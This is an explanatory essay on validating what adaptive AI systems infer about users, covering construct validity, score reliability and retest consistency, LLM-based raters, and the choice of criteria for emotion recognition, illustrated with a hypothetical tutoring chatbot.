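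If a trait is a matter of degree, a system that adapts to it should adapt to users at both ends of the scale. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tested this by giving dialogue systems the user's personality trait. Ratings of how well the systems adapted rose by 2.72 points for extraverted users but by at most 0.35 for introverted ones. The systems seem mainly to have mirrored visible energy and emotion, so saying that they adapt to extraversion would overstate what they do.

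### What should change with the score

The builder should then list which observations should and should not change with the target. For example, students who want short explanations should more often ask for shorter answers and skip to the end of long ones. Their spelling and device should not vary with this preference.

The length of a student's messages is a harder case. People who write briefly may like brief answers, but students also write briefly when they are typing on a phone or working in a second language. The builder has to decide in advance how strongly message length should correlate with a preference for brief answers, because almost any correlation can be explained afterwards. A correlation can also be too high. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a measure of socioeconomic status, which should correlate somewhat with gender because of the pay gap, but would be measuring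 the wrong thing if it correlated perfectly.

The builder makes more assumptions when turning the construct into a number. The simplest measure of socioeconomic status sets it equal to income, so doubling someone's income doubles their status. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the formula could equally be income = 4 × status², in which case doubling someone's income raises their status by only 41%. The income data are the same under both formulas, so they don't show which one is right.

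Definitions can hide assumptions. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It therefore counts false arrests as crimes and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing its scores with those of another tool that relies on arrests would not reveal the problem, because both would have the same flaw. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes a hypothetical hiring tool that measures "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years, which builds existing gender and racial pay gaps into the measure.

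Many American school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which assume that changes in students' test scores reflect how effective a teacher is. Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the measure is probably flawed.

In these examples the assumptions are written down. The tutoring chatbot's score comes from a language model, so there is no formula to inspect, and the score might depend on message length without anyone having decided that it should. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, as this one is. One practical way to check is to edit a transcript, for instance by joining several short messages into a long one, and see whether the score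 changes.

Finally, the builder has to specify what decision will depend on the score. If the chatbot wrongly gives a student a short explanation and there is a button for more detail, the student can fix the mistake with one click. If the school used the same score to put students in a less demanding class, a mistake could set a student back a year, so that use would need much stronger evidence.

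### Kane's chain of inferences

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane proposes stating these claims as an argument that leads from a person's test responses to the use of their score. Validation then means checking whether the argument is complete and coherent and each step is plausible. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* describes the four inferences in Kane's argument, which apply to user models with little change.

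The first inference, scoring, goes from an observation to a score. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the kinds of evidence that support it, such as tests of how the questions are worded and how raters are chosen and trained. For a language model, the equivalent would be to test its instructions and compare its scores with those of careful human readers.

Generalisation means inferring from this score what the person would score on other occasions or with other questions. It depends on the number of observations, how well they cover the range of situations, and whether different questions and raters give consistent results. Five sessions on fractions would be a poor basis for a claim about how a student likes to learn history.

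In education, extrapolation means inferring real-life performance from performance on a test. For a user model, it means inferring the construct the builder has named from a pattern in the data. Evidence supports this inference when the score agrees with other good indicators of the construct and is unrelated to things that should not matter.

The last inference, which Kane's followers call "implications", goes from the construct to a decision. To support it, the builder has to show that people are better off when the system acts on the score than when it does not.

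Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for a gap in another. Learning-styles questionnaires can do reasonably well on the first two inferences, since people's stated preferences are fairly stable, but the case for matching lessons to learning styles fails at the last one. Kane's approach makes such gaps easier to see because the builder has to list the decision as a separate step. However, it doesn't require the construct to exist.

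### Whether the trait has to be real

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer qualifies because heat makes the mercury expand. Borsboom and his colleagues therefore want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score, whereas Cronbach and Meehl wanted them to study the attribute's network of relationships with other attributes.

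Borsboom (2009), in a review of *Educational Measurement (4th ed.)*, illustrates the point with a deliberately silly score. It is a person's year of birth multiplied by their height, then divided by the square root of the number in their postcode. The score measures no attribute, but it might be useful for something, and Borsboom was certain that Kane's approach could be used to defend any inference drawn from it.

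The opposing view is that a construct only needs to be useful. *What are psychological constructs?* includes this view among the rival theories of constructs, under the name "pragmatic kinds". Recommender embeddings are a clear example. Nobody names the numbers in them, but a shop can check every day whether they predict what customers buy. Showing that a construct causes the responses used to measure it is often very hard. Scientists can explain how heat moves mercury in far more detail than how extraversion leads someone to tick "agree" on a questionnaire.

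The two positions differ most when conditions change. Suppose the tutoring chatbot infers from terse messages that a student wants short explanations, and 400 of a school's 1,000 students do want them. If 80% of those 400 write tersely, and so do 20% of the other 600, there are 440 terse writers, of whom 320 (73%) want short explanations. A second school has the same numbers, except that half of its students use phones and everyone on a phone writes tersely. Terseness therefore provides no information about what phone users want, and of the school's 720 terse writers, only 360 (50%) want short explanations.

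A builder who cares only about prediction could discover this problem by collecting new data, and then retrain the system. But a builder who had asked why terse writers tend to want short explanations could have foreseen it before the second school started using the chatbot.

Kearns found some evidence for this advantage in a study of AI models' test scores. A method that separated ability from error predicted results on new kinds of test more accurately than one that summarised the existing scores as fully as possible, including their random errors. But assuming a hidden ability was not enough. A standard factor model also allows for error, and its dominant factor appeared to be mostly a proxy for the models' size.

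Evidence that an inference works for one use may not support using it for another. A user embedding may accurately predict when a student will click "next", whether the student clicks because they have understood or because they are bored. That is enough for loading the next page in advance, but it is no evidence that the embedding can identify bored students if the school wants to find them.

Still, a construct can be useful without being a single hidden cause. Socioeconomic status is better understood as a summary of income, education and other things, since a pay rise increases someone's status but is not caused by it. Borsboom calls such scores composites and warns against requiring their components to correlate strongly, a requirement that suits several measures of the same thing. In *Deconstructing the construct*, Schmittmann, Cramer and colleagues, including Borsboom, suggest treating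 depression as a system of symptoms that affect one another, as when lack of sleep causes fatigue, with no separate depression causing them.

Prediction alone seems enough when the users and the use stay the same and the builder keeps checking the results. A builder who names a score or applies it somewhere new needs at least a rough account of what makes it go up and down. The tutoring chatbot's score has a name, so its builder needs such an account.

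### The tutoring claim, link by link

The builder's full claim might be that students who score above 60 prefer the short explanations, in most subjects and for the rest of the term, and learn more from them. The table divides this claim into Kane's four inferences. All the thresholds are invented.

| Inference | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| From transcripts to score | The score depends on how students react to the length of explanations | Correcting spelling or joining short messages together moves more than 5% of students across the cut at 60 |
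| From score to other occasions | Students get similar scores in October's mathematics sessions and November's biology sessions | The two sets of scores correlate below 0.60 |
| From score to construct | When the chatbot offers both lengths, students above 60 choose the short one more often than other students do | The difference is under 20 percentage points, or it disappears when all the students compared are using phones |
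| From construct to decision | Students above 60 do better on the same test after short explanations, and the others do better after standard ones | One length is at least as good for both groups |

The builder should set the thresholds before seeing any results, or they may end up counting a difference of two percentage points as success. The third test relies on students' choices, which are an imperfect guide to their preferences. If the score passes that test but fails the fourth, the builder could still offer short explanations because students like them, but would have to stop claiming that short explanations help those students learn.

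The first test needs only stored transcripts, and so does the second if students have already used the chatbot in both subjects. The builder can therefore run both before the chatbot treats any student differently.

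## Checking that the score repeats and that the trait lasts

Suppose the tutoring chatbot gives a student 66 for "wants short explanations" one week and 54 the next. The cutoff is 60, so its explanations go from about 80 words to 250. The student's wishes may have changed, but the score could also have changed for other reasons. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the model may give a different score each time it reads the same transcript. The builder may have reworded the prompt or switched to a newer model. Or the student may have asked different kinds of questions because they were revising for a test.

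A builder can tell these apart by repeating the scoring in different ways.

| Source of change | Keep the same | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the model | Transcript, prompt and model | Nothing: just run the model again |
| Prompt or model | Transcript | The wording of the prompt, or the model |
| The particular conversation | Student, prompt, model and time of year | The sessions, using several from the same fortnight |
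| Real change in the student | Student, prompt and model | The time between sessions, comparing pairs months apart with pairs days apart |

Randomness in the model affects every row, so the builder should measure it first and average several runs when making the other comparisons.

Whether differences between conversations count as error depends on what the score is meant to measure. A student's hurry on one Tuesday is noise if the target is a trait, but the system should detect it if the target is a state. A state score that never changed between conversations would be useless.

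### One run and the average of several

The usual measure of repeatability is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the things scored, such as students' transcripts, and not from differences between repeated scores of the same one:

ICC = variance between transcripts / (variance between transcripts + variance between runs)

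Suppose the chatbot's scores have a variance of 400, which is a standard deviation of 20 points. If 240 of that variance comes from differences between transcripts and 160 from differences between runs, the ICC is 240/400 = 0.60.

A builder cannot observe these two variances directly, because even the average of several runs contains some noise. The standard calculation corrects for this. With *k* runs per transcript, let MS_W be the average variance among runs of the same transcript, and MS_B be *k* times the variance of the transcripts' average scores. Then:

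single-run ICC = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (*k* − 1) × MS_W)

averaged ICC = (MS_B − MS_W) / MS_B

With four runs, the chatbot's MS_W is 160 and its MS_B is 160 + 4 × 240 = 1,120. The single-run ICC is 960/1,600 = 0.60, and the ICC for the average of four runs is 960/1,120 = 0.86. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer directly from the single-run reliability ρ:

reliability of an average of *k* runs = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 4 × 0.60 / (1 + 3 × 0.60) = 0.86

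The formula also works for human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Spearman-Brown predicts a reliability of 0.996 for the average of all nine, the same figure the study reports.

The difference between 0.60 and 0.86 matters for individual students. Suppose a student's score would average 65 over many runs, above the cutoff of 60. The standard deviation between runs is √160, or 12.6 points, so a single run puts this student below the cutoff about 35% of the time. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation and reduces that chance to about 21%.

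An ICC also depends on who is in the sample. If another school's students were more alike, with a variance of 80 between transcripts, the same model with the same noise would have an ICC of only 80/240 = 0.33. So a builder can't assume a published ICC will hold for a different group of users.

Having the model reread the same transcripts doesn't reduce the variation between conversations. Suppose that, of the 240 points of variance between transcripts, 140 come from differences between students that persist across conversations, and 100 from what each student happened to be doing in those five sessions. Scores from two different sets of sessions would then correlate at 140/400 = 0.35 with a single run of each set, 140/280 = 0.50 with four runs averaged, and at most 140/240 = 0.58 with unlimited runs. The builder had said that a correlation below 0.60 between scores from different months and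 subjects would refute the claim, so this chatbot would fail however many times the model reread each transcript.

It would be better to use the four runs on four different sets of sessions. That averages out differences between conversations as well as the model's randomness, and two such averages would correlate at 140/(140 + 260/4) = 0.68. However, it requires twenty chatbot sessions with a student instead of five.

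### Call-centre audio and 213 measures

The most thorough test of whether models infer the same user states from run to run comes from the research division of the telecoms company Orange. Krzemińska and colleagues divided 15 anonymised Polish customer-service calls, 52 minutes in all, into 552 segments. They ran three models (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) four times on every segment, giving each model the audio and an accurate transcript. They turned off caching because stored answers would have made the models look perfectly repeatable.

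The models produced 213 metrics that an adaptive system might use, from word counts to emotional tone. Krzemińska and colleagues classed an ICC of at least 0.90 as excellent, 0.75 to 0.90 as good, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and below 0.50 as poor. In single runs, 46 metrics had excellent ICCs with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 88 with GPT-4o audio and 126 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only 31 of the 213 (15%) had excellent ICCs with all three models.

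More than half of those 31 are lengths or counts of things such as words, turns and questions, and ordinary software could calculate most of them exactly. The table shows how much the single-run ICC varied between metrics.

| Metric | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the current turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| How positive the emotion is | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
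| Average length of pauses | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Caller's average response time | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Shift in how positive the emotion is | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.25 |

An ICC can be slightly negative by chance when repeated scores of one segment differ as much as scores of different segments do. The result in the last row is a problem for live adaptation, because a system that responds to a caller's mood mainly has to detect changes in that mood. Part of the explanation may be that a difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If two readings each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80, the reliability of the difference between them is (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.50.

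When Krzemińska and colleagues averaged the four runs, the number of metrics with excellent reliability in all three models rose from 31 to 89. Average pause length is one of the 58 that qualified only after averaging. A company studying whether long pauses go with dissatisfied customers could run every recording four times overnight and use the averages. A system that decides during a call whether to slow down usually relies on one run. Unless it makes four runs at once, at four times the cost, the reliability of the average is irrelevant to its decisions. Krzemińska and colleagues insist on this point because a builder could easily quote the higher figure for a product that never averages.

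The figure of 31 is limited by the weakest model, whose own count was 46, so a company that uses only one model should look at the results for the model it uses. All three models are now old, and 15 calls from one kind of service are a narrow sample. The study tested only whether scores repeat on identical recordings, so the 31 metrics still need to be tested on different calls from the same customers and compared with an independent criterion.

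### When the builder changes the model or the prompt

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more repeatable scores than its predecessor on most kinds of metric, but among metrics meant for personalization, the average single-run ICC fell from 0.98 to 0.85. An upgrade can therefore make a dependable score less repeatable.

Two models can also each give repeatable scores and still disagree with each other. Krzemińska and colleagues compared the models' values for the 31 excellent metrics. For numerical metrics, they called agreement near-ideal if the typical difference was no more than 5% of the metric's range. Only 9 of the 31 were near-ideal for every pair of models. Averaging did not solve this, since only 19 of the 89 metrics that were excellent after averaging met that standard. Averaging brings each model closer to its own typical answer, and those answers may differ between models.

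For the tutoring chatbot, a new model that scored every student eight points higher would keep them in the same order but move everyone who had scored between 52 and 60 over the cutoff. Before switching, the builder should score a sample of stored transcripts with both models, check that they rank students similarly, and move the cutoff if the new scores are generally higher or lower.

Rewording a prompt calls for the same check. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models told to answer as particular kinds of people, such as someone comfortable with risk. The study estimated how training had changed each personal attribute's effect on the models' answers, and then reworded the prompts. In all six pairs of models, re-estimating these changes after the rewording predicted new answers better than rescaling the old estimates.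 The old and new estimates had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because of an average shared by all the attributes. Without that average, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.63.

The study assigned personas to models rather than inferring traits about users, so it is only an analogy. But users' whole profiles can look alike for a similar reason, and this may have happened with the Reddit users. A builder comparing two prompts should therefore compare users with one another on each trait separately.

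### Scores that repeat but are wrong

Cao and Kosinski found almost perfect repeatability in a 2024 study described by Krzemińska and colleagues. They had ChatGPT-4 rate the personalities of 226 public figures ten times, and the ICCs were between 0.95 and 0.98. The ratings correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 with average human ratings, and the match was closer for better-known figures. The model's training data presumably included a great deal about these people, but a chatbot has no such data about an ordinary user.

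Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested a more typical case, using transcripts of 555 interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. In the same session, 518 of them had completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. Over three runs, an OpenAI model's ICCs for the five traits ranged from 0.81 to 1.00. But across all three models tested, the highest correlation between any inferred trait and the questionnaire was 0.25.

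The problem is clearest for the item "is outgoing, sociable". Its ICC of 0.93 was among the highest of the ten items, but all three models' ratings correlated negatively with people's own answers, so the models tended to rate people who called themselves outgoing as slightly less outgoing than the rest.

Repeatability cannot rule out this kind of error, because a misleading cue can affect a score in the same way every time, as the messaging job did in the earlier message-count example. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) makes the same point about models that judge research papers. The model it tested repeated its judgements more exactly than human annotators repeated theirs, but it could have been repeating the same bias.

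### How unreliability hides a real relationship

A weak correlation with a criterion does not always mean that the score is wrong. Random errors in either measure make the observed correlation smaller than the true one, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of criterion)

Suppose the chatbot's score has a reliability of 0.60. The builder compares it with a measure that has a reliability of 0.80, how often students choose the short version when the chatbot offers both. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.50 × √(0.60 × 0.80) = 0.35. A builder who didn't know about attenuation might conclude that the score had missed its target.

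The formula also works backwards, so dividing an observed correlation of 0.35 by √0.48 recovers a true correlation of about 0.50. Choosing the right reliability is difficult. The chatbot's reliability of 0.60 came from rereading the same transcripts. If the criterion comes from other sessions, differences between conversations also weaken the correlation, so the relevant reliability is 0.35 and the same true correlation would appear as only 0.26.

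The correction can also show when unreliability does not explain a low correlation. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the correlation of 0.25 was for conscientiousness, which had an ICC of 1.00. Even if the short questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.60, the corrected correlation would rise only to 0.25/√0.60 = 0.32. It could be higher if another interview with the same person would have produced quite different ratings, but nobody tested that.

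A corrected correlation estimates what the correlation would be with perfect measurements, which helps in deciding whether to collect more data or abandon the idea. But the chatbot will treat students according to the imperfect score it has, so the uncorrected correlation better indicates how well it will do now.

### How consistent people are

People's own answers also change, which limits how well any system can predict them. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best recent evidence. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running study of American attitudes and circumstances), completed a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and played economic games for real money. About two weeks later, they repeated everything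 except the interview.

In a revised version from November 2026, Park and colleagues report that people gave the same answer to 79.5% of the survey questions. Their Big Five scores changed by an average of 0.30 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This is fairly small, since the average person's score was 0.65 points from the sample's average.

Park and colleagues' retest correlation of 0.95 for the Big Five compares each person's five scores with the same person's five scores two weeks later. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes such profile correlations from the usual correlations across people, which show whether the same people score high on a trait each time. Profile correlations can be high just because most people's profiles are similar. A simulation given only people's demographic details and politics had a profile correlation of 0.73, although its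 average error was no lower than if everyone had been assigned the sample's average scores.

Choices in the economic games were less stable. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. The 2024 version still reported a retest correlation of 0.99 for the games, because its method of averaging gives very heavy weight to people whose two profiles match exactly. If 12% of people matched exactly and everyone else had a correlation of 0.54, the method would give an average of about 0.89.

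Personality scores drift over longer periods. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Roberts and DelVecchio estimated the correlation between people's trait scores and their scores nearly seven years later. It was 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. These correlations are high enough to call personality lasting, but a profile inferred at 19 could be quite misleading by 26.

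People often rate the same product differently even when their tastes have had little time to change. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had people rate the same films more than once on a five-star scale. The root-mean-square difference between two ratings was between 0.56 and 0.82 stars. If each rating is the person's real opinion plus an independent error, the difference contains two errors, and each is typically smaller than the difference by a factor of √2. Even a recommender that predicted everyone's real opinion perfectly would therefore miss their ratings by about 0.4 to 0.6 stars.

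Preferences among chatbot answers seem to be less consistent still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their preference 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better", and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The 59% figure comes from only 29 comparisons and is compatible with chance. The researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially, so choices between more similar answers might be less consistent.

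Some answers may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at people who had rated the same chatbot reply more than once on a 100-point scale. One person gave an ordinary greeting ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") scores of 10, 50 and 100. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, meaning answers people give because someone asked, without having an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues selected 44 such cases for their inconsistent ratings, so the cases do not show how common the problem is.

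In a second dataset, people rated the harmfulness of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently, and 17% of their paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. People who were less consistent also rated content as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so adding more of them to a sample would shift the result instead of cancelling out the noise.

Consistent ratings are limited evidence of validity, even when people give them. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", while another always rates how supportive the reply is. Both would look reliable on a retest, although they are rating different things.

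### Accuracy as a share of people's own consistency

If people repeat only about 80% of their own survey answers, it seems unfair to expect a model to predict all of them. In 2024, Park and colleagues therefore divided a model's accuracy by people's consistency. Simulations based on interviews with real people matched those people's survey answers 68.85% of the time. The people repeated 81.25% of their own answers, so the normalized accuracy was 68.85/81.25, or about 85%.

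*Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns against reading the 85% figure as a raw agreement rate. The simulations got about 69% of the questions right. Dividing by consistency also makes uninformative methods look good. In the 2026 version, always giving the most common answer to each question, which uses no information about the individual, was right 59.3% of the time. Dividing by the 79.5% consistency raises this to 75%.

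A deeper objection is that a model can predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. When people answer a question twice, both answers contain some randomness, but a model's prediction need not. Suppose people choose the answer they really favour 85% of the time. On a question with two options, they will agree with themselves only 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A model that knew which answer each person favoured would be right 85% of the time, so its normalized accuracy would be 85 / 74.5 = 114%.

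The model trained for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences between chatbot answers, and people repeated 73.9% of theirs when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 99%, which suggests that the model has almost no room to improve. But the best possible accuracy would be around 85% if all the preferences were about equally firm, and about 74% if about half were completely firm and the rest were random. The retest data are consistent with either case.

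In their 2026 version, Park and colleagues reported raw accuracy as the main result, alongside people's consistency. The best simulation, built from both interviews and surveys, was right 72.8% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time when retested. The simulation covered about two-thirds of the gap between those two figures. That is a real achievement, and readers can judge it more fairly from the three raw figures than from a normalized accuracy of 92%.

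Using the attenuation formula to correct for people's inconsistency over two weeks raised the best simulation's Big Five profile correlation only from 0.86 to 0.88, so most of the simulation's remaining error did not come from that inconsistency.

### How long to keep an inference

Comparing scores over short and long intervals can separate the score's reliability from the trait's stability. In the tutoring example, single-run scores from different sessions in the same fortnight correlate at 0.35. If scores a month apart correlated at 0.28, the drop would suggest that students' real positions on the trait correlate at 0.28/0.35 = 0.80 over that interval.

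If the builder has only monthly scores, three of them are enough to estimate reliability with a method that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969. Suppose scores one month apart correlate at 0.28 and scores two months apart correlate at 0.224. Multiplying the two one-month correlations and dividing by the two-month correlation gives a reliability of 0.28 × 0.28/0.224 = 0.35, the same as before. This assumes that the errors in different months are unrelated and that the score is equally reliable each time.

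With a correlation of 0.80 from one month to the next, the correlation between a student's position now and in three months is 0.80³ = 0.51. A preference for short explanations that changes this fast is only weakly a trait, so the chatbot should not carry it over from one school year to the next.

The right period depends on the retest data for each inference, but the evidence supports some rough starting points.

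| Kind of inference | Example | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| State | "Is in a hurry" | Until the end of the session, or sooner if the user's behaviour changes |
| Preference inferred from choices | "Likes short answers" | A few weeks, and only after similar choices on several days |
| Preference the user has stated | "Always use metric units" | Until the user changes it |
| Trait | "Is extraverted" | About a year for adults and less for teenagers, with new evidence added as it arrives |

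A system should not store a preference based on a single choice between two answers, because people reversed or dropped about a third of such choices within three days. It should also recheck inferred preferences regularly, because it may have changed the user's preferences itself, for instance by showing them only short answers.

A chatbot can move an old score gradually towards the average instead of discarding it all at once. To do this, it multiplies the score's distance from the average by the score's reliability and by the trait's stability over the time that has passed. Suppose the average student scores 50, and one student averages 80 over four sets of sessions, with a reliability of 0.68 for that four-set average. The best estimate of this student's level today is 50 + 0.68 × 30, or about 70. With a stability of 0.80 a month, the estimate falls to the cutoff of 60 after a little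 over three months. After that, the chatbot should go back to standard explanations unless newer sessions support short explanations.

The builder should also review the scores whenever the model or prompt changes, however recent the scores are. If the builder still has the transcripts, the new model can score them again. If the builder has deleted them to protect students' privacy, the old scores can stay in use only if the two models' scores agreed closely on a test sample.

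## Choosing what to check the inference against: the case of emotion

Suppose the tutoring chatbot gets access to a webcam so that it can offer help when a student is frustrated. A student scowls at a fractions problem, and the system records frustration. Three people who watch the video agree that she looks frustrated, but the student says she was concentrating. The inference is right if the criterion is the observers' judgment and wrong if it is the student's own report, even if the system gives the same result every time it analyzes the video.

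The choice of criterion therefore determines what a successful test shows. A system can identify how students look to others if it agrees with people who watch the videos, and what students say they feel if it agrees with the students themselves. A program that warns "this email sounds angry" should agree with readers, because the writer wants to know how the email will come across. A chatbot that tries to comfort people should agree with what they say they feel.

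In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each hold two unscripted conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot. A vision model inferred emotions from their faces, GPT-4 inferred emotions from their words, and afterwards the participants reported which emotion they had felt. People kept serious, concentrated faces even when they reported positive emotions, so the inferences from their words were more reliable. However, GPT-4 had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation, which the robot had steered towards a chosen emotion. Someone judging the faces alone might well have agreed with the vision model.

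### Six criteria for emotion

| Criterion | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' labels | How the person comes across | Feelings the person hides or shows in an unusual way |
| Posed expressions | What people think an emotion looks like | How faces move when nobody is posing |
| Self-report in the moment | What the person notices feeling and is willing to say | Feelings they have not noticed or cannot name |
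| Later self-report | How the person remembers the episode | Brief changes, and whatever they have forgotten |
| Physiology | Bodily changes, such as sweating | Which emotion goes with them |
| Behaviour | What the person does, such as hanging up | Why they do it |

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that meta-analyses covering hundreds of experiments have found no bodily pattern that reliably identifies an emotion. When people are angry, for example, the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Although a physiological sensor does not itself depend on anyone's opinion, researchers looking for such a pattern also need some other way to decide when their participants are angry. They usually ask the participants or rely on their own judgement, so the sensor can be no more trustworthy as a measure of anger than that decision.

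Behaviour has a similar problem, because people freeze, flee and attack in defence for reasons other than fear, though scientists have treated these actions as signs of it. A company that only wants to know which callers will hang up can use hanging up as the criterion, without mentioning emotion.

Posed expressions are convenient because the researcher knows which emotion the person was trying to show. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) reports an analysis of 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker watching a man in a Porsche back into his Harley. Other people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke. The actors used the standard face with at least moderate consistency and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. If skilled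 actors vary this much, a system trained on textbook poses will probably do badly with ordinary users.

A builder who wants to know what users feel has no better starting point than self-report. It is imperfect because people can have an emotion without noticing it, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words (alexithymia). Asking in the moment also interrupts people and may change their mood, while asking later relies on memory. The builder can then check whether users' answers fit the situation and what they do next.

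### What a scowl shows

Barrett and colleagues set four requirements for reading an emotion from a face. For a scowl to indicate anger, people must scowl often when they are angry (reliability, in a different sense from the repeatability of a score) and rarely when they are not (specificity). Both results must hold across studies and populations (generalizability). There must also be independent evidence that the people who scowled were angry (validity). Barrett and colleagues found that studies almost never address validity, so their review concentrates on the other three requirements.

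They count rates of 70–90% as strong evidence, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. They cite a meta-analysis by Durán and Fernández-Dols that covered 76 studies with 4,487 participants and six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the rates for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%.

Barrett told the Waisman Center (2019) that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they may also cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. A later article by Barrett, quoted in *Darwin Was Wrong*, gives about 35%, but that figure includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl. People also scowl when they are concentrating. Most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the emotion linked to it, so specificity is largely unknown.

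Smiles can also be a poor guide to happiness. In two studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced a "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and supposedly shows real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did.

Faces seem easy to read in many experiments partly because participants choose from a short list of words that leaves out other sensible answers. When experimenters provide stories about people who are puzzled or determined, for instance, participants match those stories to scowling faces. In a meta-analysis of 87 experiments, people matched faces from their own culture to the expected emotion about 72–93% of the time, but 95% of the studies used posed faces, and in nearly all of them people chose from a short list. When Srinivasan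 and Martinez let people from several countries write any word they liked, the faces closest to the standard expressions got the expected label only 25–49% of the time.

The method also affects results across cultures. Between 1969 and 1975, researchers used multiple-choice tasks in a few remote South Pacific societies and mostly found strong agreement with Western labels. Studies since 2008 have covered more societies, often with less restrictive methods, and have found much less agreement. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, see a threat to attack in the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to show fear.

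*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. In one of its experiments, as described by Barrett and colleagues, participants heard a story and picked the face that matched it. They did better than chance only when one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant. This research concerns how people interpret faces. By 2019, Barrett and colleagues had found no study that systematically measured the spontaneous expressions of people in such societies during emotional events.

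### Replies from the other side

Barrett's main opponents support basic-emotion theory, which holds that certain emotions evolved with characteristic expressions and is most closely associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman. They expect people's expressions to vary around the typical one, and they attribute much of this variation to people hiding their feelings or following local rules about what to show. On this view, a low rate of scowling among angry people could mean that many are suppressing a scowl.

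Some evidence supports them. When Ekman asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look in various stories, American students chose the intended emotion from six options 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger. For fear the rate was 18%, about the 17% expected from guessing. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* cites research in which people watched amusing or sad films, and observers' ratings of their faces were associated with the feelings the viewers reported. *A New, Better BET*, an earlier defence and revision of the theory, concludes that the theory survives the complaints that it relies on multiple-choice evidence and cannot account for context.

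Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner gave a different answer in an article published alongside Barrett's review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of both articles, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they argue that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body, in ways that vary with culture and situation. They think research limited to six emotions and the face misses most of this range, and that large datasets and machine learning could map it. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* takes this approach, analysing 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan and identifying 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

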